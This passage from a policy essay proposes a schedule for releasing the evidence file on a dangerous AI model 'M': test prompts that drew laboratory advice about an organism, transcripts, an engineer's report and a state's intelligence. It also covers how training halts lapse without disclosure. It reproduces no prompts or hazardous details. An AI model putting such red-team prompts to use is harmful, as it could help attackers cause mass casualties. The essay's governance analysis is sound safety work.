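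These deadlines would not suit M's transcripts. When researchers set a date for publishing a software flaw, they put pressure on someone who can fix it, but nobody can fix people's vulnerability to a disease in 90 days. Even a new vaccine would protect people only after a long vaccination campaign.

### A schedule for the file on M

Some AI secrets stop being sensitive as quickly as software flaws do. Finke assumes that the best American models are about seven months ahead of China's, so a training technique that only M's developer knows today could be common next year. Publishing it once rivals have it would help them little.

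Unlike the training technique, the prompts become more dangerous to publish as the capability spreads. If a model that anyone can download becomes as good as M at laboratory advice, the prompts that worked on M may work on that model too, and publishing them would help far more people than before. It is therefore reasonable to release the training technique once rivals have the capability, but that would be a very bad condition for releasing the prompts.

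A schedule for M might look like this:

| Part of the file | When the body releases it |
| --- | --- |
| The result, the threshold, the specialists' doubts and any dissent | The day the halt begins |
| Results for each volunteer, without names | Within 30 days |
| The managers' decision to shelve the engineer's test | After 30 days, if the developer's own records prove it and the engineer is safe |
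| The engineer's name | Only when she agrees |
| The substance of State B's report | After one year, unless the panel upholds an objection |
| How State B got the messages | When State B agrees, with a review after 25 years |
| The developer's training technique | When other developers have published it |
| The prompts | When they no longer produce dangerous advice from any model the public can use |
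| The transcripts and the name of the organism | No date, but new specialists review them every five years |

The panel could be the same three people who rule on commercial secrets. If the panel makes no decision, most of the file should be released, since otherwise a supplier could keep it secret by stalling. The prompts and transcripts should stay secret unless the panel decides to release them, because a mistaken release could kill people and would be irreversible.

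The engineer may need protection for the rest of her life. In 2026 ISCAP upheld the secrecy of a 1963 telegram under the exemption for human intelligence. But the body can release what she reported, without her name, once other records contain the same facts.

### Will suppliers accept a release date?

State B may decide not to report M if it knows that its report will become public in a year. Governments already expect each other to protect shared information for longer than that. The American order presumes that unauthorised release of another government's information causes damage, and it lets agencies withhold records even after 25 years if a treaty forbids automatic release.

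A permanent veto would be worse, because if State B's report turned out to be false, State B could hide the mistake by claiming that even admitting it would endanger a source. The services that handled Curveball might have used such a veto to keep his story secret.

State B and the body could divide control over what is published. State B would keep its veto over anything that reveals how it got the messages, and the body would publish a yearly score for each supplier based on how many of its reports proved accurate. A supplier that expects a score will send fewer weak reports, but it may also hold back an early tip that is correct but uncertain. The body should therefore judge each report against the confidence the supplier stated. If State B gives ten claims a 30% chance of being true and three of them are, it should score well.

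### A halt that lapses without disclosure

The body has an incentive to delay publication, since nobody can criticise evidence they haven't seen. The agreement could counter this by making a halt expire unless the body discloses more. Under a related World Trade Organization rule on food safety, a government may provisionally restrict a product when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but must look for more evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

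For M, the body could base the first 90 days of the halt on the short public statement and the closed file. To extend the halt, it would have to publish the volunteers' results and a reply to the developer's objections. To keep the halt in place after a year, it would also need a second trial, run by other laboratories, with public results. Finke recommends a much longer term for an agreement that limits training, five years with a possible two-year extension, but that term does not depend on disclosure.

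A rule that made the body publish the transcripts or end the halt would do the most harm when the danger was greatest, because the body would have to either give attackers the laboratory advice or let companies train more models like M. The agreement should list in advance what the body must publish, and leave out anything that would help an attacker. If publishing even the listed items proved too dangerous, as it might for a model that breaks into computers, two-thirds of the council could renew the halt for another 90 days, with every state's vote made public.

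State A could also refuse access for the second trial until the term expires, so time during which a party obstructs the body's work should not count toward the term. Finke points out that fixed terms also let developers who expect a limit to end spend the remaining time preparing to resume, and let lobbyists plan their campaigns around the expiry date. Renewal should therefore be automatic once the body has published everything on the list, so that a company can't count on winning a vote every few months.

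If the body fails to publish and the halt lapses, other companies should be free to train again. M should stay locked up until the body has reviewed it separately, because a missed deadline is not evidence that M is safe.
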